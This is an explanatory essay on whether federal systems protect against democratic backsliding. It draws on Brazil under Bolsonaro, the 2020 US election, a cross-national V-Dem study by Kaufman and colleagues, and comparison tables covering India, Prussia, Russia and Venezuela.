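Brazil's governors were in a stronger position when Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019. They raised much of their own revenue, ran health and education services, and commanded the military police, who keep order in the states. Thirteen of the 27 governors had allied with him, but several soon broke away. Most governors imposed COVID-19 restrictions against his wishes, and Brazil's Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that they had the power to do so.

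The police were a greater worry, because many officers supported Bolsonaro. In 2021, 25 governors publicly promised to keep their police within the law. Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election by 1.8 percentage points. In January 2023, a mob attacked government buildings in Brasília. All the governors condemned the mob, including the governor of the Federal District, whom a Supreme Court justice had suspended over the security failures.

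Federalism helped, but national institutions probably did more. The national electoral court confirmed the result within hours, and military commanders later testified that they had refused to help Bolsonaro overturn it. Kaufman and colleagues make the plausible but hard-to-prove argument that strong local parties had kept him from building the disciplined majority he would have needed to capture the courts.

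The 2020 American election is better evidence for federalism, because states run American elections. Republicans fully controlled 22 states, whose 219 electoral votes fell short of the 270 needed to win. Trump asked Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" the 11,780 votes he needed, and Raffensperger refused. Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits over the election and lost 61, most of them in state courts. Even judges with known Republican ties rejected his claims nearly two-thirds of the time.

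State control also gave Trump more places to apply pressure, and his allies submitted false lists of electors from several states. Vice President Mike Pence had to refuse to use them. Still, a president who appointed the officials who count the votes would have had a much easier task.

### Comparing federal and unitary countries

Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether federal countries generally resist democratic backsliding better. They examined 105 countries that had been democracies for at least eight consecutive years between 1974 and 2021, using scores from V-Dem, a project that collects experts' ratings of political systems. A country counted as backsliding if its liberal democracy score fell significantly below its earlier peak and at least two other indices also declined.

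| | Federal democracies | Unitary democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 18 | 87 |
| Experienced backsliding | 22% | 20% |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 50% | 53% |

Backsliding was somewhat faster and deeper in the federal countries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Measures of how much power regional governments held also showed no clear relationship with backsliding.

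This is good evidence that federalism is not a dependable safeguard, but weak evidence that it does nothing. Only four federal countries backslid: the United States, Brazil, India and Venezuela. If federalism halved the risk, one would expect about two cases among the 18 instead of three or four, and this kind of test can't detect such a small difference. Large and divided countries are also more likely to choose federalism, and they may be harder to keep democratic with or without it.

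Other researchers disagree about how encouraging the exceptions are. *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* concludes that federalism gives no protection "except perhaps in unusual circumstances", because the two levels of government are too entangled for one to insulate itself from the other. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026) calls federalism an opportunity that can preserve local democracy and slow a national autocrat. The two positions are close on the facts, and how much a delay helps depends partly on whether an election is coming. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium Introduction* (2024) counts 28 countries with federal or similar systems, containing almost half the world's people, so even a safeguard that works only sometimes affects many people.

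### When federal systems held

Kaufman and his co-authors propose two conditions. States need control over important functions such as policing, courts and elections, and the president's opponents, or independent members of the president's party, need to govern enough states. The German and Indian cases suggest a third condition, that the national executive must obey the courts.

| Case | States' own money and forces | Courts | Opposition in large states | Outcome |
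|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Strong | Obeyed | Yes | President left office |
| Brazil, 2019–23 | Strong, but police loyalty in doubt | Mostly obeyed | Yes | President left office |
| India after 2014 | Limited | Sometimes blocked the centre | In a minority of states | States slowed the decline |
| Prussia, 1932 | Strong, but unused | Ruling changed little | Yes, as caretakers | State lost its independence |
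| Russia after 2000 | Weakened by the centre | Upheld the centre's control | Very little | Regions lost their independence |
| Venezuela after 1999 | Weak | Under the president's control | In a few states | Autocracy |

If a state lacks its own revenue, a national leader can punish it without breaking any law. Weingast explains in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* that central governments have an incentive to centralise a federation so that they can decide who receives its benefits. Once a region depends on money from the central government, its voters may support the ruling party for fear of losing that money.

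Prussia shows that these resources are useless if officials won't use them. Its ministers had police and party organisations, but they had no majority and little hope that anyone would join them in resisting. They faced a severe form of Weingast's coordination problem, because resisting alone could have meant civil war.

The condition about opposition parties is harder to interpret. The BJP's popularity won it most of India's states and helped Modi override his critics, so its control of the states may be partly a sign of his strength rather than a cause of it. Likewise, Trump and Bolsonaro might have failed in 2020 and 2022 simply because they were less popular. Four countries are too few to separate these explanations, and the researchers developed their theory partly from the same four.

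State officials who defy a president of their own party are the least dependable part of federalism's check on the executive. Georgia's Brad Raffensperger and Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House, both refused to help Trump overturn the 2020 election. In the 2022 Republican primaries, Raffensperger survived a Trump-backed challenger, but Bowers lost by a wide margin.
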